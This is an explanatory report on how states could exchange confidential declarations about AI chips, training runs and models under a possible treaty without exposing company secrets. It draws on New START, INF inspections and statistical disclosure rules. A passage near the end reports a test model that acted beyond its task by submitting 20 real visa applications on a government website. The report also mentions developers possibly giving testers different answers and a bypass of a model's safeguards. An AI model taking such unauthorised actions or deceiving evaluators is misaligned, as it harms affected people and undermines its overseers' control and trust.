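# Protecting AI companies' trade secrets in confidential declarations between states

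## Why would an AI treaty declaration contain company secrets?

In arms control, a declaration is a formal statement of facts that a state gives its treaty partners, who may check it. States have long declared missiles, chemical plants and nuclear material to one another. Researchers have proposed agreements to limit or monitor the most advanced artificial intelligence, and these would also need declarations, covering how many AI chips a country has, where they are, and which large models its developers have trained and how. No such treaty is in force. Most of the facts in these declarations would come from companies, which keep many of them secret from competitors. Governments would therefore need a way to collect and exchange this information without handing it to rival companies or rival states.

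*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes what the declarations would be for. A rule might cap the number of operations that go into training a model, or require certain safety tests before a developer releases a model widely. A state's treaty partners would then want to know that its reported uses of AI chips comply with the rule, and that it has left none out. Baker and colleagues use "declared" to mean self-reported, preferably by means that keep the content confidential, and they most want to protect models, data and code. Their scheme covers only work that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months, which spares small users and puts nearly the whole burden on a few companies that would lose a great deal if their secrets leaked.

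### The terms

Compute means the chips that train and run AI models, or the amount of calculation those chips perform, which engineers count in operations (FLOP). Outsiders know only roughly how much compute a company uses, and a declaration would state the figure. For example, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, with a range from 1.25 to 2.19 million.

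Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A declaration need not contain the weights of Anthropic's Claude models, but it might have to identify those weights so that inspectors could later test the right model.

Article 39 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, provides an international definition of trade secrets. The text, which the Taiwan Intellectual Property Office reproduces, sets three conditions. The information must be secret, meaning that people who normally deal with such information do not generally know it and cannot readily get it. It must have commercial value because it is secret. And whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The mixture of data on which a company trained its latest model would probably meet all three conditions, if the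 company restricts access to it. Anthropic's total spending commitments would fail the first, because the company disclosed them in its share prospectus. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) cites the prospectus and puts them at about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. The breakdown by site and by month could still be a secret.

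Article 39 lets the holder of such information prevent others from acquiring or using it "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". Such conduct includes breach of contract and breach of confidence, according to a note to the article that the training company Vskills reprints in *Undisclosed information*.

Confidential business information is a wider legal category that includes trade secrets and other company data that a government or treaty body must not disclose. The start date of a planned training run might qualify even if a court would hesitate to call it a trade secret. State secrets are different because a government decides what counts as one, on grounds of national security. The number of chips in a military cluster is an obvious candidate. The categories can overlap. A company's test results on how far its model helps someone build a weapon may be confidential business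 information when the company writes them down and also a state secret once an official has read them.

A tiered regime sorts declared data into levels and sets who can read each one, from the general public to a few named officials or only people at the site. In an AI treaty, the public might see a country's total compute, partner governments might see a list of data centres, and training code might never leave the developer's building.

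New START, the treaty on strategic nuclear weapons between the United States and Russia, had two such levels. The parties signed it in April 2010 and it took effect in February 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020). Twice a year, each side sent the other a full update of its data. Between updates, they exchanged notices about the status and location of weapons, and telemetry, the measurements a missile transmits in a test flight. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, lists these items among those the United States withheld after Russia suspended the treaty in 2023. The public got six numbers, three for each country. The U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2012) lists 1,737 warheads for the United States and 1,492 for Russia. Readers could compare those figures with the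 treaty's ceiling of 1,550, but could not work out from them how many SS-18 missiles Russia had. In *New START Aggregate Numbers Released*, the weapons analyst Kristensen called the first release "slim picking" compared with what the earlier START treaty had made public.

### Who holds the chips and the models

The New START exchange described only weapons that one of the two governments owned and operated. The chips and models in an AI declaration would mostly belong to companies that no state owns. Some of these companies are publicly traded. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that SpaceX, the parent of the AI developer SpaceXAI, joined the stock market in June 2026 and Anthropic in November.

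*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses a dataset of about 500 large AI clusters compiled from public sources. Companies' share of the total performance rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in early 2025, while the share held by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. The remainder had mixed ownership. The largest public machine in the data, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had 22% of the performance of Colossus, the largest company machine at the time. These estimates are well over a year old, and the dataset covers only 10–20% of existing capacity. Pilz and colleagues suspect that it understates the private share because companies publish less about their systems than public owners do. Public owners likely do publish more about scientific machines, but a classified military cluster would not appear in public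 sources, so the 15% omits any such clusters.

Newer estimates based on chip sales also suggest that companies own most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Most of the rest probably does not belong to governments either. In its notes on chip ownership, Epoch AI names smaller cloud companies as the most important group among the other owners. It counts mainland Chinese buyers separately and warns that this category does not mean ownership by the Chinese government. Even "sovereign AI" projects, which governments outside the United States support in their national interest, appear to belong mostly to companies. These projects made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025.

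Companies also own every data centre that Epoch AI lists as a past holder of the record for computing capacity since August 2024. The three largest by electrical power in November 2026 appear below, with power estimates from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). About four in five of these estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order could be wrong. Colossus 2 ranks first by computing capacity.

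| Data centre | Estimated power | Owner | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | Oracle | OpenAI |

The last two columns seldom match. Epoch AI found that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory are part of parent companies that own very large numbers of chips. No government controls Anthropic, for example, which has the newest published accounts. According to The Tech Portal, its seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote through a single share, and a trust elects four of the seven directors.

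### What private ownership changes

A defence ministry can declare its missiles using its own records. To declare a training run at New Carlisle, the American government would have to ask both Amazon, which would know the chips and the power supply, and Anthropic, which would know the model, the data and the code. At Colossus 2, which has three users, the owner might not know which chips had been used to train which model. Before a state can share such records with a partner, it needs some legal power, contract or promise that allows it to obtain them.

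Under New START, the state that shared its data was the one that would suffer if the data leaked, and it received the other side's data in return. Under an AI treaty, the government would learn what its partner is doing, while a company that never signed the treaty could lose the lead it had paid for. Governments would therefore probably accept more risk than the companies would choose for themselves. The companies would probably declare as little as they can, which is a problem for the treaty too, because a declaration with little detail is hard to check.

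Cold War secrecy was aimed mainly at other countries, but AI companies also have rivals at home. Anthropic has at least as much reason to keep its training methods from OpenAI as from a foreign laboratory, and a government office that collected declarations from both companies would hold both sets of secrets. It is also not always clear who counts as a rival. Google develops models that compete with Claude, supplies Anthropic with compute and, according to The Tech Portal, owns a stake in it worth more than $100 billion. Google must know roughly how many of its own chips Anthropic rents, but it presumably does not know what Anthropic does on Amazon's. A rule that only distinguished foreign readers from domestic ones would not address either problem.

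The treaty partner may also be a market for the company. OpenAI serves around one billion users worldwide, and its plans include a data centre in the United Arab Emirates that Epoch AI lists as owned by G42, an Emirati company. A government that receives a declaration about OpenAI may also be a customer, the host of its chips and a backer of a local competitor. Some of the declared facts would be worth money to that competitor even if they had no military value.

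The exchange may also be lopsided. Under New START, each side disclosed about as much as it learned, since the American and Russian warhead totals were 1,457 and 1,447 by September 2020, according to the U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2020). With AI, American companies would have far more hardware to declare than Chinese ones. In the data of Pilz and colleagues, the United States had about 75% of AI supercomputer performance and China 15%. A Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. However, a smaller developer can have methods that are just as valuable.

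### The rocket plant in Utah

The contrast between state-owned missiles and company-owned models is too simple. Contractors built the missiles, and one treaty brought foreign inspectors to a contractor's fence for more than a decade.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. According to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, it allowed each side up to 30 inspectors to watch one former missile plant on the other's territory around the clock. The Americans went to Votkinsk, a closed Soviet city. The Soviets went to Magna, Utah, where the Hercules Corporation had made rocket motors for the Pershing II missile until June 1987. Magna was the only American defence plant ever under continuous Soviet inspection, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*. The inspectors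 arrived in the summer of 1988, and the last of their Russian successors were due to leave by 31 May 2001, the Deseret News reported.

Hercules had current business to protect there because it still ran a rocket motor plant inside the fence, with 400 to 500 vehicles passing in and out each week. A history published by the Federation of American Scientists describes how the government and the company kept the inspectors away from the plant. They enclosed the 185-acre area with two miles of double fence and built a single exit road for every vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile or its longest stage. The Soviet inspectors could patrol the fence and monitor all departing vehicles, but they could inspect only those with cargo larger than a Pershing II first-stage motor. American escorts went everywhere with them, which the general in charge said was "to make sure they do what they have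 to, but no more". Hercules also trained its whole workforce in security precautions. The general said the company cooperated after a difficult start.

Both governments involved their own arms industries in the arrangement. The head of the Votkinsk production association, Hercules's nearest Soviet counterpart, joined the first planning visit to Magna. The United States hired a subsidiary of Hughes Aircraft to supply up to 23 of its 30 inspectors at Votkinsk. For AI, this would be close to letting one developer's engineers monitor the entrance to another developer's site.

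The inspections were probably tolerable because a rocket motor is a large object that has to leave by road, so the inspectors could measure what came out of the gate without learning how Hercules mixed its propellant. Inspectors could count the chips entering a building in a similar way, but they couldn't check a training run from the gate, because its products can leave through a cable and a rule about how a developer trained a model concerns what happens inside. The Pershing motor was also a discontinued product with one customer, the American government, which already knew its specifications and had agreed to give the missile up. Hercules had no Soviet sales to lose. An AI treaty would concern products that companies are currently selling, often in the treaty partner's own market, and the government might know very little about them.

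The New START pattern would fit some military AI with few changes, because a cluster that a government builds and runs for classified work is government property. But armed forces also use commercial models, and their relationship with the companies that supply them is not quite the old one between ministry and contractor. Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon in 2026 over military-use agreements, as Moran (2026) notes in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*. A government that has to negotiate over how it may use a model does not control it as it controlled the Pershing missile, and a declaration about the model's military use would contain both a state secret and a company secret.

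## Which declared facts would help a rival?

Some facts in an AI declaration would help a competitor a great deal, while others are already on the internet. Baker and colleagues distinguish between declaring who owns large clusters of AI chips and declaring how companies use them. A declaration of ownership would cover the data centres and the chips inside, and might include a registry of individual chips. A declaration of use would contain model weights, training data, the prompts and answers of deployed models, and the training code. "Code" here mainly means the algorithms, including a model's architecture and the numerical settings of its training. The declaration would also contain anything else needed for checking, such as intermediate results of the calculation and figures on how heavily the chips were used.

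Baker and colleagues consider declarations of use far more sensitive than declarations of ownership, since a rival that obtained weights or algorithms could profit from them directly. A list of data centres would help a rival less. An enemy could use the list to pick military targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite a similar risk. Facts about ownership can still have commercial value, especially when a reader combines several of them.

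### The items one by one

The table lists the declared facts from least to most helpful to a commercial rival. The order is a judgement, and a hostile army would rank the sites much higher.

| Declared fact | What a verifier learns | What a competitor gains | What outsiders can already estimate | How fast the secret ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sites and power | Where to inspect, and roughly how much computing a site can do | The pace of a company's expansion | A lot, unless the owner hides the site | Plans age once building starts |
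| Chip numbers | Whether a country has enough chips for a forbidden training run | The scale of a company's investment | Some company totals, to within about 30% | Within months, as new chips arrive |
| Owner and tenant | Whom to ask about a cluster | How much a customer depends on each supplier | The main tenants of large sites, but seldom their shares | When the contract changes |
| Training dates | Whether the declared work accounts for the chips' time | When to expect a new model | Little before release | Mostly at release |
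| Training compute | Whether a model exceeds a limit | The cost of the model, and clues to its size | Rough figures for some models, none for many new ones | Within months of release |
| Test results | Whether a model has a dangerous ability | Its weak points and its chances of release | A lot for released models, little for others | Mostly at release, except for dangerous details |
| Incident reports | Whether safeguards work | Arguments to use with customers, or an open weakness to attack | Only what becomes public | When the developer fixes the fault |
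| Training data | Whether forbidden material went in | Sources, filtering and mixture | Little | Slowly, perhaps over years |
| Architecture and settings | Whether the declared training could have produced the model | A recipe without the cost of the failed experiments | Most of the architecture of open models, little for closed ones | Unclear, because later models may reuse them |
| Weights | Whether inspectors are testing the right model | The model itself | Nothing, unless the developer publishes them | Market value falls within months, other uses last longer |

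Outsiders can already learn about data centres' sites and power use. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes what a government could learn without anyone's permission. Commercial satellites can show details smaller than a metre, and infrared images show the heat that chips give off. A government can also use data on the energy reaching a site to estimate roughly how many operations its chips perform. Customs records and large payments point to shipments of chips. All of these methods have gaps, and a determined state could try to hide a data centre by building it underground, pumping its heat into a large body of water, or putting it inside a power plant. An American cloud company that advertises its capacity has no reason to hide its sites, so declaring them would add little to what its rivals know.

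Chip numbers are more sensitive when the declaration is detailed. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers may be able to spread one large training run over many smaller sites. Clusters of around 5,000 chips could then matter to a verifier, and a list that included them would show a rival much more of a company's network than its few famous sites do. Scher and Thiergart also discuss verifying chips' locations by timing the signals they exchange with servers around the world, which might reveal only each chip's general area.

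Tenancy does not fit neatly into either kind of declaration. Suppose a cloud company learned that one of its customers rents nearly all its other capacity from a single supplier, whose new site is a year late. The cloud company could then charge that customer more, because it would know the customer had nowhere else to rent. Treaty partners need to know whom to ask about a cluster, but they seldom need each tenant's exact share, so that figure could stay with the national authority, the government office that collects declarations from companies.

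Before a model's release, a competitor can use the dates of its training run to predict when it will come out. After release, the dates are mostly harmless. A verifier may also want much more than the start and end dates. In the "compute accounting" that Scher and Thiergart describe, a data centre keeps a registry of what its chips do and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. A detailed registry would be a record of the developer's research, and a rival could probably see from it how many experiments came before the main run, and when a run failed and had to start again.

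Training compute and test results may not stay secret. Baker and colleagues imagine one rule that would require developers to publish one or both for every frontier model. Anyone with an account can already test a released model, although a dishonest developer might recognise the testers and give them different answers. A test result's sensitivity depends mostly on its detail. A "pass" or "fail" reveals very little, but a full transcript of a test in which the model helped to plan an attack could serve as a set of instructions.

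An incident report describes something that went wrong, such as a user getting past a model's safeguards. A competitor could use the report to win over customers, which would embarrass the developer but not give away any technology. A hostile state could exploit the same weakness until the developer fixes it. Incident reports are unusual because the commercial harm is modest while the security harm can be serious for a few days or weeks.

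For the last three rows of the table, the verifier often has a narrow question but needs an enormous amount of material to answer it. Baker and colleagues give the example of a developer that honestly declares training data containing prohibited biological sequences. A person or program has to search the whole collection to find those sequences, although nearly all of it has nothing to do with biology. Customers' prompts raise a further problem because they contain the customers' secrets as well as the developer's. Architecture and settings matter to a verifier who wants to repeat part of the training and check whether it gives the declared result.

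### What a rival can work out from two numbers

Engineers estimate the training compute of a language model with a simple formula:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the individual weights) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) the model trains on. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

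Suppose a state declares that a developer used 5 × 10²⁶ operations and 50 trillion tokens (5 × 10¹³) to train a model. A competitor can estimate the model's size from these two figures, although neither describes its design. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so dividing 5 × 10²⁶ by 6 × 5 × 10¹³ gives roughly 1.7 trillion parameters. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, or 3.3 trillion in this case, so the competitor can also estimate what the model costs to run. That would help it guess how far the developer could cut its prices.

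Chip numbers and dates, combined with the total number of operations, similarly reveal how efficiently a developer uses its chips. A cluster of 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in 150 days. If the developer declares 5 × 10²⁶ operations, its chips reached about 39% of their peak. Developers work hard to raise this percentage. A rival whose chips reach only 30% would learn that it could probably get nearly 30% more computation out of the hardware it already has.

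The formula is only approximate for sparse models. Each token passes through a fraction of their parameters, so N must count only these active ones. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba used 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active. With the active number, the formula gives about 36 trillion tokens. Using the total instead would give 3.4 trillion, which is too low by a factor of more than ten. If the model in the earlier example were sparse, the 1.7 trillion parameters would be the active ones, and the whole model could be several times larger.

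Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and learns from their scores, also makes the estimate less accurate. Generating an answer takes about 2N operations per token, and the developer may discard many answers without training on them. If a fifth of the declared operations went into reinforcement learning, and the 50 trillion tokens covered only the earlier training, N would be about 1.3 trillion. The rival's estimate would be 25% too high but still useful.

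Outsiders already estimate models' training compute when they can. Epoch AI rates its estimate for DeepSeek-V3, whose weights are public, as "confident" and its estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as "speculative". It gives none for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. Rivals would therefore learn the most from declarations of training compute for the newest closed models, which are also the ones a treaty would be most likely to cover.

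Negotiators could avoid much of the problem by requiring developers to declare less. To enforce a limit of 10²⁷ operations, a treaty partner needs to know only that the run stayed below it. From that and the 50 trillion tokens, a rival could calculate only that the model has no more than 3.3 trillion active parameters. Alternatively, the developer could declare the exact compute and leave the number of tokens out of the same tier, since anyone who knows two of compute, tokens and active parameters can calculate the third.

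### When a national total exposes one company

An AI treaty might publish each country's total number of AI chips, much as New START published total warheads. Even though a total doesn't name any company, it can help one company estimate how many chips a rival has. Suppose three companies own all the AI chips in a country. Alder has 500,000, Birch has 300,000 and Cedar has 50,000, so the government publishes a total of 850,000. Birch subtracts its own chips and finds that Alder has at most 550,000, which is only 10% above the true number.

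Statistical offices face the same problem when a few companies dominate an industry. A simple precaution is to publish a total only if at least three companies contribute to it, but the total of 850,000 would pass. sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a chapter of a European handbook for statisticians, recommends the p-percent rule instead. If no companies pool their figures, the closest estimate anyone can make is the second-largest company's estimate of the largest, so the rule tests that one. A total is unsafe if

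X − x₁ − x₂ < (p ÷ 100) × x₁

where X is the total, x₁ is the largest contribution and x₂ is the second largest. The left side is what remains after removing the two largest companies, and it equals the error in Birch's estimate of Alder. The office chooses p according to how large it thinks that error should be. At p = 15, the remainder of 50,000 is below 75,000, which is 15% of Alder's chips, so the government should not publish the total. At p = 10 it could just do so, because 50,000 is not less than 50,000.

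sdcTools considers it essential to keep p confidential, and a small change to the example shows why. If Cedar had 80,000 chips, the total of 880,000 would pass at p = 15, and Birch's estimate of 580,000 for Alder would be 16% too high. But if Birch knew that p was 15, it could infer from the publication that its estimate was at least 15% too high. Dividing 580,000 by 1.15 gives about 504,000, which is within 1% of the truth. This is awkward for a treaty, because the parties would normally write down the rules for publication. They could put p in a confidential annex, or let each government choose its own.

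The rule also assumes that Birch knows nothing about Cedar. But analysts publish estimates of how many chips AI companies have, and suppliers know what their customers ordered. sdcTools describes a stricter version that allows for such knowledge. If Birch could estimate Cedar's chips to within 30%, about the precision of Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI, it could correct most of its error. At p = 15, the companies other than Alder and Birch would then need 250,000 chips between them before the total was safe. The government must also add up each company's sites before it applies any of these rules. Otherwise, ten data centres owned by three companies would be counted as ten contributors, and the total could seem safer than it is.

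The simplest of several remedies is to publish a range. Under sdcTools's formula, the top of the range must be at least 25,000 above the true total in the original example (75,000 minus 50,000), so a range from 750,000 to 1 million would be enough. Coarse rounding has the same effect. Rounding to the nearest half million would work, but rounding to the nearest 10,000 would not, because Birch would know that the total was no more than 855,000.

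Two countries could also merge their figures. If companies in an allied country had another 100,000 chips, Birch's estimate of Alder from the joint total would be 30% too high. Merging works only if the ally does not also publish its own total. Alder could also agree to publication. The rule would then protect Birch, the largest company that had not agreed, and the total would pass at p = 15, because Alder's estimate of Birch would be about 17% too high. Delaying publication helps when companies are buying chips quickly, since last year's total gives a poor estimate of what Alder has today.

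The government can also withhold the total, which statisticians call suppression, but it usually has to withhold another figure too. In an example from sdcTools, an industry produces 56,600 million euros' worth of goods, and two of its three branches produce 47,600 and 8,002. Anyone can subtract to find that the third produces 998, so statisticians must also hide another branch's figure to protect that one. An AI treaty could allow the same subtraction by publishing a country's total compute next to the amount the government owns. Even when several figures are missing, the remaining row and column totals can narrow a hidden number to a small range.

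### What the US Geological Survey withholds

The US Geological Survey (USGS) publishes yearly statistics on minerals, and it has to protect the data of some very small groups of companies. Only one operation in the United States, in Nevada, produces lithium on a commercial scale. *Lithium* (Jaskula, 2026) therefore gives a "W", for withheld, in place of the US production figure for every year from 2021 to 2025.

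Withholding production alone would not have protected the company. Jaskula publishes imports, an estimated 3,800 tons in 2025, and exports of 2,000 tons. He defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, adjusted for changes in stocks, so a reader who knew consumption could work out production. He withholds consumption too. His world total of about 290,000 tons excludes American output, so readers cannot find that output by subtracting other countries' production from the total.

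A competitor can still work out a ceiling on American production and learn whether it rose, but not the figure itself. Jaskula gives net imports as a share of American consumption only as "more than 50%" for recent years. In 2024, net imports were 1,330 tons before any adjustment for stocks. If stocks hardly changed, consumption must have been below 2,660 tons and production below 1,330. The same calculation gives a ceiling of 1,800 tons for 2025, and USGS (2026) also reported that American production rose that year.

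USGS's *Tungsten* (2026) similarly gives imports and exports but withholds consumption, industry stocks and the amount companies recycle. Governments could publish AI compute in this form, with a broad range and a note on whether the total had risen. No foreign government needs the Nevada figure to judge whether the United States is keeping an agreement, but a treaty partner would probably need the exact number of chips. It would receive that number in a confidential tier, and everyone else would see the range.

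### How long a secret stays valuable

Delay protects a company only if its secrets lose value in the meantime. One clue to how fast they do is how quickly developers who publish their weights catch up with those who don't. Epoch AI measured this lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using an index that combines many tests. It took the best open model available on that day and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The lag averaged four months, or six if the open model's score had to be strictly higher. For January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI had found an average of three months.

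These figures suggest that a test score or a release date is not worth protecting for long. If anyone can download an equally capable model by the summer, a competitor gains little from learning how well a closed model performed in January. A delay of six months to a year would probably remove most of these facts' commercial value.

The true lag may be longer, however. Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, and that leading companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong forum analysis, concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same held for Epoch AI's index, the lag would be nearly eight months instead of four. On a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, open models trailed by about seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. More recent models may have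 narrowed the gap again. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's revenue growth.

Knowing the exact lag would not be enough to decide how long to protect weights. When a free model performs as well as an old closed one, few customers would pay for a stolen copy of the old one. But a rival could still study the old model's weights for clues to the developer's methods, look for weaknesses that the developer's newer models share, or remove the safeguards. The old model may also still be better than any open model at one dangerous skill, even if an open model matches its average score across many tests, and a hostile state might want the weights for that skill alone.

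It is even harder to estimate how long an unpublished method will stay exclusive. The lag measures how long others take to reach the same result, which they may do by a different route without learning the leader's method. A technique that makes training cheaper can also be reused in later models, so it may be worth more than any single set of weights. Some of the catching up may already depend on leaks. Open developers can train on a closed model's answers (distillation), and they may also benefit from theft or from staff who change jobs. A method that nobody leaked could therefore stay exclusive for much longer than four months.

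A treaty that opened every file after a fixed period would work much better for dates and scores than for methods. A company would need a chance to show that its secret training code or data was still in use before anyone released it.

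## How can a government obtain the data from its companies?

A state can reliably declare only what it can lawfully collect and check. A government can get a company's records by requiring them by law, asking the company to cooperate, or making cooperation a condition of something the company wants, such as an export licence or a public contract.

A government must use compulsion to get data from a company that doesn't want to disclose any, but this usually requires a statute, and companies can challenge it in court. A voluntary agreement can start sooner and may give officials deeper access, because the company helped to write the terms. However, the company can also withdraw, so a treaty partner would have little reason to rely on the agreement. Conditions on licences and government contracts bind any company that needs the licence or contract, but they provide no data about a developer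 that buys its chips domestically and sells nothing to the state.

### The American voluntary scheme

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets up a voluntary review of AI models that are good at hacking (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark to help decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. An earlier draft set the period at 90 days, according to Straight Arrow's *New executive order asks AI companies to share models with Trump admin*.

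The order makes this access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but leaves agencies to write them. It also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the United States. A company whose secret leaked would have to rely on another law or a contract, so its protection depends heavily on the framework the agencies later drew up.

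The government has not published that framework. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on 3 August that it was complete, but the official it cited gave no details. In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still could not tell which models the framework covered, who had access to the text, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Organisations on the left and the right have asked the government to release it, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Such secrecy would be a serious problem in a treaty, because a partner state cannot judge whether a declaration is complete without knowing which models developers had to show to their government. A government can publish its rules for collecting data while keeping the data confidential.

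The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal standards agency. Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that predate the order gave NIST access to their major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These agreements did not include every leading developer or provide for public transparency about the tests.

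Access to a model would help a government declare test results, but not much else. Section 3 does not cover chip numbers, training dates or training compute. The Congressional Research Service expects participating companies may face more probing questions about architecture and training data. It also points out that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

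Britain has already met the first of these problems. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement and has no statutory power to require companies to submit them. Semafor reported that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model in September 2026. If a British treaty declaration had depended on that test, the government would have had to leave the result blank.

The American scheme is less voluntary than it looks. The order rules out using section 3 as authority for compulsory licensing, but section 5 leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. Straight Arrow's reading that the order bars any mandatory requirement is therefore too broad. Within two weeks of the order, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down its Fable 5 and Mythos models, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal,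 Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) called this the most significant official incursion into an AI company's operations so far.

Amazon, Anthropic's landlord at New Carlisle, prompted the takedown by telling officials about a way around Fable's safeguards. A government can evidently learn a lot about a developer from its suppliers, although a supplier may have its own commercial reasons for talking. The episode may also make developers volunteer less information if they think a candid answer can get a product shut down within hours.

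### The reporting duty that lasted less than fifteen months

The United States once came much closer to collecting the contents of an AI declaration. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry. It required developers to share information about their systems with the Commerce Department and to report the computing systems that could train them, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ* (2024) described. For most models, the duty began at 10²⁶ training operations. Developers had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of safety tests. Owners of very large clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

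In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule under Biden's executive order on AI that would have required covered companies to report quarterly. Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had made the rule final. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* notes that the order's testing requirements ended too.

The order covered most of what a treaty partner would want to know about large training runs, but a new president could cancel it with a signature. A partner that had accepted American limits in exchange for this data would have lost its source within fifteen months, even if every company had been willing to continue. A statutory duty would be harder to remove, and a treaty could require each party to enact one before the first declaration was due. The chemical weapons treaty already works this way, and the United States has a statute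 that implements it.

### Federal demands for incident reports

In October 2026, the White House began to demand information about AI accidents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts an incident that Anthropic had disclosed. A model in testing was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but it found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The government's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded on 9 October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm. It called this a national security duty and not a voluntary step, according to *US requires AI companies to report incidents* by UA.News. UA.News found no mention of how the government would monitor compliance or punish a company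 that did not report.

*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on 15 October. The task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process. *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (MeriTalk, 2026) reports that two days after the meeting, the task force's chair, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, cited the visa case as a reason to consider mandatory reports. The task force has 120 days to make its recommendations, until February 2027.

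NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency published voluntary guidance on 16 October. According to Hoefer, it defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's controls. The definition includes incidents that affect nobody outside the company, but excludes those caused mainly by an outsider's hidden instructions. The guidance also covers near misses, and it recommends that developers keep tamper-resistant logs and reconstruct what their agents did. A treaty would need a shared definition of this kind, because otherwise a country that counted near misses could appear far more dangerous than one that counted only injuries.

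By November, the task force was also offering incentives. Michael reported progress on national standards for developers' incident reports, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Accounts of the meeting differ on who would receive legal relief. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, describes a plan for agencies to limit liability for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious incidents. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies that suffer attacks because AI overwhelmed their defences, and CNA similarly mentions operators of critical infrastructure. If Geller is right, a developer whose own agent carried out an attack might gain nothing from reporting it.

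That difference matters because a candid report can be used as evidence against the company that wrote it. It may show what failed, what the engineers knew and when they knew it, and Hoefer points out that this would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher. A company that fears a lawsuit will probably let its lawyers shorten the report. Protection from liability could produce fuller reports, but people harmed by the incident might find it harder to get compensation. One compromise would bar the use of the report itself in court but let plaintiffs and prosecutors prove the same facts with other evidence.

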